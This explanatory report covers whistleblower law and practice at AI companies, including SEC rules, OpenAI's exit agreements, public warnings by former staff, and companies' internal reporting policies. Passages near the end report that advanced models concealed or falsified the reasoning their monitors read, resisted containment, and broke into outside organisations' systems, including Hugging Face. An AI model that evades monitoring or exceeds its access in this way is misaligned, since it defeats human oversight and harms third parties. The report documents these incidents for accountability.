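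These cases are also weaker precedents than their penalties suggest. They are settlements, and the SEC noted in *In re Foot Locker* (2026) that its findings bind nobody else. Courts have rarely had to decide how far the rule extends. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, raised the possibility that the word "person" reaches further than the agency's powers. OpenAI could have made that argument in court, but it would have been unlikely to win because it issues equity to investors and employees.

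Rule 21F-17 protects only communication about possible securities violations, although the lawyers' complaint also discussed the dangers of AI at length. As with Aschenbrenner's memo, weak security would probably matter under the rule only if OpenAI had misled investors about it.

### The senators' letters and the missing outcome

Whistleblowers gave Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican with a long record on whistleblower law, the letter to Gensler, and he shared it with reporters. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI's policies appeared to have a "chilling effect" on whistleblowers' right to speak up and be paid for it. In July, five other senators wrote to Altman, asking him to confirm that OpenAI would remove any terms that penalised employees for raising concerns and to explain how it was meeting its safety commitments.

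On 1 August, Grassley (2024) sent his own letter to Altman with three questions and a two-week deadline. He first asked whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive provisions and could send the new versions. Second, he asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had agreed. Third, he asked how many SEC investigations OpenAI had faced in that time. The second question was the most useful, because the answer would have shown whether the consent requirement operated in practice. But Grassley was in the Senate minority at the time and could not compel OpenAI to reply.

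At the start of August, Altman wrote on X that in May OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, along with the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity. Voiding those provisions went further than the promise not to use them. He did not mention the requirement to seek consent or the waiver of awards, the two terms that most directly concerned the SEC.

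No outcome of the complaint is public. An SEC spokesperson told Legal Dive that the agency does not comment on whether a whistleblower submission exists, and AIWI's case study lists no disclosed action. The SEC may have declined to investigate, closed an inquiry without charges, or left one open. It usually announces penalties but seldom says when it has dropped a case, so a penalty is the least likely explanation for the silence. Grassley later introduced a federal bill that would prevent AI companies from using contracts to waive whistleblower rights.

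### What a confidentiality agreement can still forbid

With the non-disparagement terms gone, former OpenAI employees could criticise the company, but they still had to keep its secrets. This seriously limits anyone with a security concern, who may have to describe a system to show that it is insecure.

Employers have a legitimate interest in such agreements. A company may forbid its engineers to give a training method to a competitor or the layout of its network to a newspaper, but it may not use the agreement to stop them from reporting to the SEC. California also requires separation agreements to let people discuss conduct at work that they have reason to believe is unlawful, though this requirement does not allow them to publish trade secrets.

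The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives broader protection for reports to government. It provides immunity under both federal and state trade-secret law for confidential reports to officials and lawyers. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which keeps it out of the public record. The immunity also covers contractors and consultants. Employers are supposed to mention it in their confidentiality agreements. If an employer leaves it out of an employee's agreement, the employer cannot claim extra damages or legal fees from that employee.

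Like most whistleblower statutes, the act does not cover reports of a weakness that is alarming but lawful. Its immunity also applies to trade-secret law and does not mention breach of contract, so a company might still sue over the agreement itself. A court could well refuse, however, to enforce the agreement against someone who reported confidentially to the authorities.

The immunity does not cover disclosures to the press. A trade secret is legally protected only while its owner keeps it secret. An official who receives it in confidence can investigate without destroying its value, but a newspaper that prints it permanently ends the secrecy. An employee who gives a reporter technical details can therefore face a claim for damages, even if the story is accurate and important and the employee sent the same details to an official first.

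Taking documents carries a further risk, because the statute protects disclosure but does not excuse obtaining material unlawfully. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had removed documents and given them to his lawyer. He claimed the immunity, but a federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case at the outset because the court did not yet know what he had taken or how he meant to use it. The judge also ordered him to return the documents.

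The amount of material a whistleblower copies also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), a former employee who accused a defence contractor of defrauding the government had copied about eleven gigabytes of files. The federal appeals court that covers California held that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether whistleblowers might sometimes be excused, but said they would have to show why they reasonably needed what they took. In 2017 a federal judge in San Diego was more receptive, allowing an internal auditor who had copied records from his employer, a bank, to argue that whistleblower law justified it.

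An employee with a security concern therefore has good reason to take as little material as possible. In the hypothetical case of the readable weights, copying them would prove the engineer's point, but it would also be the theft she was warning about. She could instead record the file's location, its permissions and the date, and ask a lawyer before copying anything.

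## Open letters, Senate testimony and public resignations

From late May 2024, most former OpenAI employees could criticise the company as long as they kept its secrets. Some did so within two weeks, in an open letter written with colleagues from Google DeepMind. Over the next two years, others testified to legislators or explained their resignations online. Most gave general warnings about where the industry was heading, but William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, also made a claim about the company's security that an investigator could check.

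### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven came from OpenAI. The other two were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there. Seven signed by name and six stayed anonymous, including all four current OpenAI employees. Nanda was the only named signatory who could have lost a job at a frontier company. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

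The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems and have little duty to share it. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account, yet confidentiality agreements allow employees to raise concerns only with the company itself. The signatories added that ordinary whistleblower law focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

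1. No agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and no retaliation for such criticism through a person's vested equity.
2. A verifiably anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. A culture of open criticism, in which current and former staff may also raise concerns with the public as long as they protect trade secrets.
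4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

OpenAI had largely met the first of these demands twelve days earlier, when it released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms. The demand about confidential information was much more ambitious, because it covered disclosures to the press, the channel with the least legal protection. The signatories agreed that people should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should use the anonymous process first once an adequate one existed. Until then, they wanted employees to remain free to go public, which would have given any company that accepted the terms a strong reason to set up the process quickly. A company could fairly have objected that its employees would decide whether the process was adequate.

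OpenAI told The New York Times that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. OpenAI also pointed to an anonymous hotline and to its Safety and Security Committee. The technology site VentureBeat noted that OpenAI had announced the committee only a week before the letter. Many of the committee's members sat on OpenAI's board. A hotline and a committee of directors help people reach the board, but not a regulator or an independent organisation. OpenAI did not commit to the four principles in these replies, though it and other companies later published policies on raising concerns.

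The insiders' letter attracted attention in Congress, where Senator Warren and Representative Trahan of Massachusetts cited the Times report on the insiders' warning in a letter to Altman. A year later, Bommasani and colleagues listed whistleblower protections among the key means of making AI companies more transparent, though others had also recommended them. The insiders' letter described no incident and quoted no internal document, so its signatories risked little under their confidentiality agreements, and the companies had no factual claim to rebut.

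### William Saunders's testimony

Saunders, one of the seven named signatories, had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff. On 17 September 2024 he testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) he said that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security, despite its public claims. He said that for long periods while he worked there, he or any of several hundred fellow engineers could have used vulnerabilities to get around the access controls and take OpenAI's most advanced systems, GPT-4 among them.

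Saunders said that engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's controls. He did not allege that anyone had stolen a model, or that an outsider could have done so directly. He gave no dates, did not describe the vulnerabilities and did not say whether OpenAI had fixed them. An investigator could still test his claim if given OpenAI's records of past permissions, vulnerability reports and access logs.

The claim is also relevant to Aschenbrenner's memo about foreign spies. If hundreds of engineers could copy a model, a foreign government would only need to recruit one of them or take over one of their accounts.

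The rest of the testimony mostly concerned safety. Saunders said OpenAI had pioneered some of the testing for dangerous capabilities but had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour. He said that leaders and key researchers on the superalignment team had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed. He asked for independent testing of models before and after release. He also wanted legal protection for insiders and a clear point of contact in government, since employees may not know whom to call.

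Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, and the company announced changes around that time. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that in the week of the hearing OpenAI put the Safety and Security Committee under Zico Kolter and gave it far-reaching powers to monitor safety measures. A few weeks earlier, the company had agreed to give a federal institute access to new models before and after release. Neither change shows whether engineers could have copied GPT-4, a claim OpenAI does not appear to have publicly confirmed or denied.

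### Speaking to Congress and speaking to the press

A person who tells a Senate subcommittee about weak security has some legal advantages over a person who tells a newspaper. California's section 1102.5 protects employees who testify at a hearing held by a public body, but it does not mention the press. The testimony must still concern a suspected violation of law, the condition Aschenbrenner would have struggled to meet. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects reports of fraud made to members and committees of Congress. Federal civil servants have a general right to give Congress information, but employees of private companies have no equivalent right.

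Congress can also compel people to testify. A private non-disclosure agreement does not excuse a witness from answering a subpoena, so someone who is unsure what their agreement allows may prefer to be subpoenaed. A company can sue a newspaper's source for defamation, but it usually cannot sue a witness over testimony to a legislature. Knowingly lying to a congressional inquiry can be a crime, which is one reason to give testimony more weight than an anonymous quotation.

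These advantages shrink when the hearing is public and the information is a trade secret. A private briefing for committee staff about a suspected violation of law would probably qualify for immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, but a public hearing is not confidential. A witness who explained in open session how to bypass an access control would run much the same risk as if they had told a reporter. Saunders told the senators what an engineer could have stolen but did not explain how.

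### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced in posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He had changed companies because of Anthropic's reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*, a report by the Polish broadcaster RMF24 on his interview with The Wall Street Journal.

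Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed that no rival would act responsibly, so they had to reach superintelligence first. He also wrote that executives and senior researchers expressed fears in private that they toned down for the press.

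His complaint, as summarised in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), was that the safety work at both companies was inadequate to the pressure on it, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He did not claim that this work was fake, and he published no internal document and described no security fault or skipped test. The next day, in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, but feared that it would have to, because companies under pressure to race cut corners. This suggests that he had no specific misconduct at Anthropic to disclose, rather than that he was withholding it.

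Two of Coxon's Anthropic colleagues replied publicly while still employed there. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (the work of making models act as people intend), said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern tended to rise with seniority. He said researchers had only methods that nudge models towards better behaviour.

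These replies support Coxon's account of what people at Anthropic believe. They can't confirm what executives say in private, and they don't show that the beliefs are right.

Neither company had commented when the Associated Press reported the resignation (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk then said AI development needed to slow down. Coxon's posts, which had more than 150 million views after two days, may have hastened those statements, but there were other pressures. In July more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for a slowdown two days before Coxon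 resigned. Over the summer, models from both companies had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

Coxon was one of the first people to leave Anthropic over the risks of AI. Axios noted that other researchers, particularly from Google, had also resigned over safety, but only after years of work and presumably after their shares had vested. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested.

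### The New York City Council hearing

On 5 October 2026 Coxon repeated his warning to the New York City Council, which was considering several bills on AI. He told members that on the current path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. Kokotajlo asked for more transparency and a slower pace of development. Asked about competition with China, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said that AI companies were building an adversary at home, an AI that does not share human aims.

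Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also sent representatives, who testified under oath. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, said only Meta had agreed to attend before the council threatened subpoenas, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Musk's company SpaceXAI did not attend even after receiving a subpoena.

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk of a catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she did not know and did not think it mattered whether the figure was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was acceptable. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Dwyer did not claim that the risk was negligible, so her answer was consistent with what the former employees had said, but it gave the council no figure to compare with Hubinger's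 estimate.

Council members also asked about researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired for allegedly sharing information about AI agents that had acted without authorisation. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that Dwyer said she had taken no part in the decision and did not know why it was made. She added that OpenAI's policies protected employees who report safety concerns from retaliation. Those policies do not establish why the company fired these researchers, and the council would have needed a different witness to find out.

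One of the bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines when an AI company breaks the law. Only someone who could prove a violation would be rewarded, so testimony like Coxon's would earn nothing. State law may help some witnesses more. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects current and former employees who testify before an elected local body, and it covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety as well as violations of law. It would probably not help people who worked in California.

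### Unnamed sources on unreleased models

On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Staff were debating whether to keep such models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first.

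Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking it. They also said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. In the replies Mills reported, neither company disputed the account of how the models behaved.

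Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and those who are worried have more reason to talk to a reporter. An outside evaluator with access to the models could test whether the models conceal their reasoning, but the public cannot do this or tell how many of the sources had seen the behaviour themselves.

### Publicity and speculation

Sceptics suspect that such warnings are advertising, since saying a product could end the world implies that it is very powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports a related charge, that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour established companies. When Coxon resigned, both companies were preparing to go public, and Anthropic was reportedly hoping for a valuation of close to $2 trillion.

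Coxon denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. He still owned equity in OpenAI, so his finances do not settle the matter. But he gave up shares that he could have kept by waiting two months, and the slowdown he wanted would probably have reduced the value of his OpenAI equity. Hubinger's reply is also hard to explain as marketing. A company might gain from seeming to have a dangerously powerful product, but it gains little when a senior researcher admits that it has no plan for controlling that product. Axios added that its reporters had spoken to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly worried.

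The charge that the warnings are speculative is harder to answer. Axios called them impossible to validate, even as it urged readers to take them seriously. Nobody can check a 10% chance of extinction against past cases, and people who build AI may be sincere and still misjudge its future, like anyone else. Marks tried to support the forecast by citing models that had hacked their way out of test environments and into real companies. Those incidents are good evidence that developers cannot yet reliably control or contain their models, but much weaker evidence about extinction, which depends on what future models can do and how people respond.

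Forlini (2026) made the more practical complaint that Coxon did not tell the public what to do. Coxon's posts, which the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ translated in *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, did support agreements between American companies on the pace of development, and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But these are proposals for governments and companies, and an ordinary reader could do little with them beyond writing to a politician.

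### General warnings and specific disclosures

A general warning such as Coxon's can help a legislature decide whether an industry needs new rules, but it is of little use to an investigator, who needs a system, a date or a document to start from. If Coxon had written that Anthropic cut a particular test from four weeks to one to meet a launch date, the company would have had to confirm, deny or explain it, and a regulator could have asked for the test records. But he would also have revealed internal information, and Anthropic could have accused him of breaching his confidentiality agreement.

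General warnings carry less legal risk because they are mostly opinion. Without a valid non-disparagement agreement, an employer has little basis for suing a former employee over an opinion. Current employees face more risk because few whistleblower statutes would cover a forecast. In California, they might argue that a public call for regulation is protected political activity. Hubinger and Marks seem to have relied mainly on Anthropic's tolerance of criticism.

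The risks of sharing details became clearer in October 2026, when Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, the researchers the council had asked about, published a letter about their dismissal from OpenAI. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him only that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking intellectual property, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

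OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), the company said it had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It did not say what the three had shared. As in Aschenbrenner's case, the company alleges a leak, the researchers say they were careful, and outsiders cannot check the material against the company's rules.

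Employees can lower the risk of disclosing specific information by giving it to an authority in confidence. Before the New York hearing, Menin invited current and former employees to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). Trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to local officials, so a confidential report to the council about a suspected violation of law could qualify.

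## What AI companies promise staff who report concerns

An employee who is not ready to approach a council or a regulator can start with the company's own reporting system. OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for theirs, so outsiders can check what each company promises and where a report could stall.

### The case for reporting internally first

People inside the company can usually fix a security fault fastest. The engineer who runs a file system can restrict access to an exposed folder the same afternoon, while a regulator would first have to ask the company what the folder contains.

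An internal report also keeps a weakness secret until someone repairs it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, want outsiders to check whether companies follow their own safety rules, but they warn that such reviewers learn where security is weak and may store that information insecurely. They cite 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A regulator's staff could mishandle such information too.

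Colleagues also have context that outsiders lack. OpenAI (2026) says in its Raising Concerns Policy that evaluating and resolving safety concerns may be "a high context endeavor". For example, someone reading a log might think a model had reached the internet from its sandbox when it had only contacted a dummy server that another team set up for the test.

Some evidence from other industries suggests that internal reporting works. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a page from its campaign for companies to publish their policies, cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. The study found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not have been the cause, since a well-run company might both encourage complaints and break fewer rules.

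The argument for reporting internally first depends on the company acting on the reports it receives. AIWI found that in most of the AI and technology cases it has collected, people raised the concern internally and usually went outside only after that failed. Like Beri and Baker's sample, the collection misses most reports that got a problem fixed quickly, so it cannot show how often internal reporting succeeds.

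### OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies

OpenAI published a three-page policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a thirteen-page version on 12 January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers only breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models require. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it has not published.

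Some details of Anthropic's system come from its answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic described protection for people who report concerns outside the company.

| Question | OpenAI (January 2026) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
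| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services to OpenAI | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| What they may report | Misconduct, or a risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | The Integrity Line, by voice or in writing | NAVEX, a reporting tool |
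| Who handles the report | The compliance team with subject experts; for misconduct, often HR, legal or security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report concerns that officer |
| Time limits | For misconduct, a reply within 2 business days and an update within 30 days | AIWI's summary mentions none |
| Access to the board | Compliance may refer a report to a board committee | The officer updates the board on substantial cases |
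| Retaliation | Prohibited, including subtle forms such as isolation | Prohibited; the company considers internal reports legally protected |
| Reports to authorities | Allowed without telling OpenAI | Protected, by Anthropic's own account |

OpenAI accepts reports about a wider range of concerns than Anthropic does. Anthropic's reporting policy could still cover many security concerns, because the company's scaling policy in force in December 2025 set standards for protecting the weights of its more capable models.

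OpenAI extends its protections to former employees only in the European Union, where the law requires it. Someone in the position of William Saunders, who testified seven months after leaving, would have to rely on a statute for protection. A company can hurt people who have left, for instance by excluding them from a tender offer. OpenAI also protects contractors, but asks them to raise concerns with their own employer first unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

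OpenAI's definition of retaliation covers even subtle punishments but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". A manager could easily describe a subtle punishment that way.

The 2024 complaint to the SEC objected to OpenAI's consent requirement. OpenAI now addresses that objection by telling staff they are always free to report to an authority and need not notify the company in advance. It names Congress and the California attorney general's hotline, among others. The promise does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR, or to the press except in limited circumstances under European law. In announcing the policy, OpenAI (2026) adds that its confidentiality agreements still prohibit staff from revealing trade secrets, except in protected disclosures.

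### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

In January 2026, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their whistleblowing policies. Google and Meta do publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, as does Microsoft, which AIWI does not rate. Publicly traded companies must also let employees complain anonymously about accounting. A researcher at Google DeepMind cannot learn from these codes or complaint channels who would investigate a report about a dangerous model, or how long the investigation would take.

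xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had a policy but kept it private. Its stated reason, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), was that the policy "only applies to xAI employees". That is a weak reason, since OpenAI's policy also applies to its own workforce and is public.

### One report from submission to closure

Suppose the engineer who found the readable weights works at OpenAI. Her manager tells her to wait until after the launch, so she writes to the Integrity Line anonymously. OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that would identify her. But her manager already knows she complained about the folder, so she may not stay anonymous for long.

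The compliance team then has to classify the report. If a company rule restricted access to the folder, someone may have committed misconduct by opening it to more people. In that case, OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days, checks for conflicts of interest, and assigns an investigator who gathers documents and interviews people. She should get an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

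If no written rule restricted access, her report is at most an AI safety concern, and OpenAI's policy sets no deadlines for such concerns. The compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, a process OpenAI says is not a formal investigation. The team can therefore close the matter by finding that a senior manager knew about the folder and chose to leave it open until the launch, even though that decision was what worried her.

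At OpenAI, a report about an executive could stall at the end of the misconduct inquiry, when the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. The policy has no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders, an omission AIWI also criticises.

At Anthropic, the engineer's report would go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Under the scaling policy then in force, he and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, also decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, so he might have approved the arrangement she was reporting. A complaint about Kaplan would go to the president, Daniela Amodei, who is Dario Amodei's sister, and one about Dario Amodei would go to Kaplan. An employee could reasonably hesitate to rely on this process, even though all three might handle a report fairly.

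An employee who reports a concern might never get a useful answer. OpenAI promises to tell an anonymous reporter when it has finished reviewing a safety concern, but not what it found. It warns that not every concern will be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction", and its policy offers no appeal. An anonymous reporter also has to keep checking the Integrity Line for questions, because OpenAI may not pursue a report that is too vague.

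Finally, she could be investigated herself. OpenAI counts improper system access, mishandling restricted data and unauthorised disclosure as misconduct. These rules are sensible, but people often find security faults by seeing something they were not supposed to see.

Jasmine Wang, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, says she accidentally opened an executive's e-mail that an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes. OpenAI has not confirmed that this was the reason for her dismissal. In a statement printed in the Financial Express article *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

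The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's directors and safety committees, including the two bodies to which the compliance team can refer a safety concern. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they warned their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking up. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that OpenAI polices its safety staff more strictly than its own behaviour. Koch leads AIWI and is not a neutral observer. OpenAI could, without contradicting itself, support outside evaluators and still punish employees who send them the wrong material, but it has not shown that this is what happened.

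### Scores and staff surveys

Whistleblowing specialists and employment lawyers helped AIWI compare OpenAI's 2024 policy with the European Union's whistleblowing directive and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. AIWI then sent OpenAI thirteen recommendations. In a preliminary review, AIWI found that the 2026 version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when the recommendations arrived, so AIWI may not have caused the changes. AIWI counted the new deadlines as an improvement, although they apply only to misconduct.

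AIWI also criticised the lack of information about appeals and the compliance team's independence. It noted that OpenAI does not promise the monthly updates that California's SB 53 requires for reports made through the anonymous channel the law mandates. The review assessed only the written policy, so OpenAI may do more in practice.

AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce OpenAI's promises in court, because American employment contracts usually preserve the employer's right to dismiss staff at will. California courts have sometimes been more willing to enforce company policies. In *Foley*, the court rejected the manager's public-policy claim but let him argue that his employer's dismissal guidelines had become part of his contract. That argument usually fails if the employee has signed an explicit at-will clause.

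The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), part of the Winter 2025 AI Safety Index, scores policies item by item. It gave three companies 9, 7 and 9 for provisions specific to AI safety, and gave the other five zero. All three got 10 for protecting reports that a company had broken its safety commitments. Two of them got 8 for protecting reports that a company had deceived evaluators, regulators or the public, and the third got zero.

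AIWI lists scores by company for a separate item, whether non-disparagement terms leave people free to report safety concerns. Anthropic got 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got zero. The same five companies probably received the zeros on AI safety provisions too.

A company may score zero because it has disclosed nothing, even if its staff have some protection. High scores also need some caution. Anthropic's marks rested partly on its own survey answers, because it had not yet published its policy when the institute assessed it.

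AIWI's transparency ratings measure only what companies publish. A company reaches the first level by publishing its policy and the second by publishing results, such as the number of reports, how they ended, and how many of the people who made them later left. No AI company has reached the second level, whereas a 2024 study found that 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing. AIWI reports that Anthropic has promised to monitor its whistleblowing system and have it reviewed internally and externally, but has not committed to publishing the results regularly.

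There is little evidence on whether staff trust these systems. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier companies and found that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about it. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken the training on internal whistleblowing, which would discourage anyone who was quietly considering a report. AIWI gives no percentages for these findings. It has also opened a survey to staff at six companies, including Microsoft's AI division, with questions about the industry meant to identify respondents who do not work there.

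*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% said they feared an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. The question covered both dangerous models and exaggerated product claims, and "AI workers" is a much larger group than the staff of frontier developers, so the 82% figure does not show how many people at OpenAI or Anthropic have withheld a serious warning.

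Some insiders bypass their company's reporting system but stay anonymous. AIWI has documented 16 anonymous cases and 6 in which the person is named, and reports that anonymous disclosure through journalists has recently been far more common than going public by name.

### Lawyers, grants and anonymous questions

AIWI advises employees with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they report it, even internally. It puts them in touch with other nonprofits and with lawyers who work for free. A lawyer can check the employee's contracts and equity terms, explain which statutes apply and help record the facts without taking company documents. The company's own lawyers cannot do this for the employee, because they must act in the company's interest.

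The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, goes further and advises people generally to avoid internal channels. AIWI supports this warning by citing that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. But about three-quarters of the people who received SEC awards had also reported internally first, so a high share is unsurprising. An employer also cannot easily punish someone for a confidential tip it never learns about. The figure shows that internal reporting exposes people to retaliation, but it doesn't measure how many of those who report internally suffer it. Stephen Kohn, who leads the center, has a law practice that gives him experience but also an interest in whistleblowers going to the SEC.

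AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion for people who are unsure whether they have a concern. An insider can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. The insider and AIWI choose the experts together. The service suits general questions, such as whether a certain kind of test is adequate for a certain risk. It is less useful for questions about a security fault, because the details an expert would need are often confidential. Asking such a question is also unlikely to count as a protected disclosure, since the experts are neither the employer nor a public authority.

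AIWI also offers defence grants to AI whistleblowers. A grant can help someone pay for a dispute they could not otherwise afford, but it is unlikely to replace several hundred thousand dollars a year in pay and equity, and it cannot renew a visa.

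## The WhatsApp security chief's lawsuit against Meta

Attaullah Baig, who says he was WhatsApp's head of security, reported his concerns to his managers, to Meta's chief executive and to two federal agencies. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, dismissed him in February 2025, and he sued. His case concerns users' data on a messaging service rather than an AI model, but Meta also develops AI. The suit is the clearest test so far of whether securities law protects an employee who complains that too many colleagues can access something they should not.

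### The allegations and Meta's reply

Baig joined WhatsApp in September 2021. Soon afterwards, according to the complaint quoted by CyberScoop, he and Meta's central security team ran an exercise in which staff acted as attackers. He says it showed that about 1,500 WhatsApp engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could move or steal it "without detection or audit trail". William Saunders made a similar claim about hundreds of engineers at OpenAI, but Baig cites a specific exercise, which should have left records. Bloomberg Law's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025) reports his allegation that security faults allowed account takeovers affecting 100,000 users a day. He also alleges that Meta blocked features his team had built to reduce the harm.

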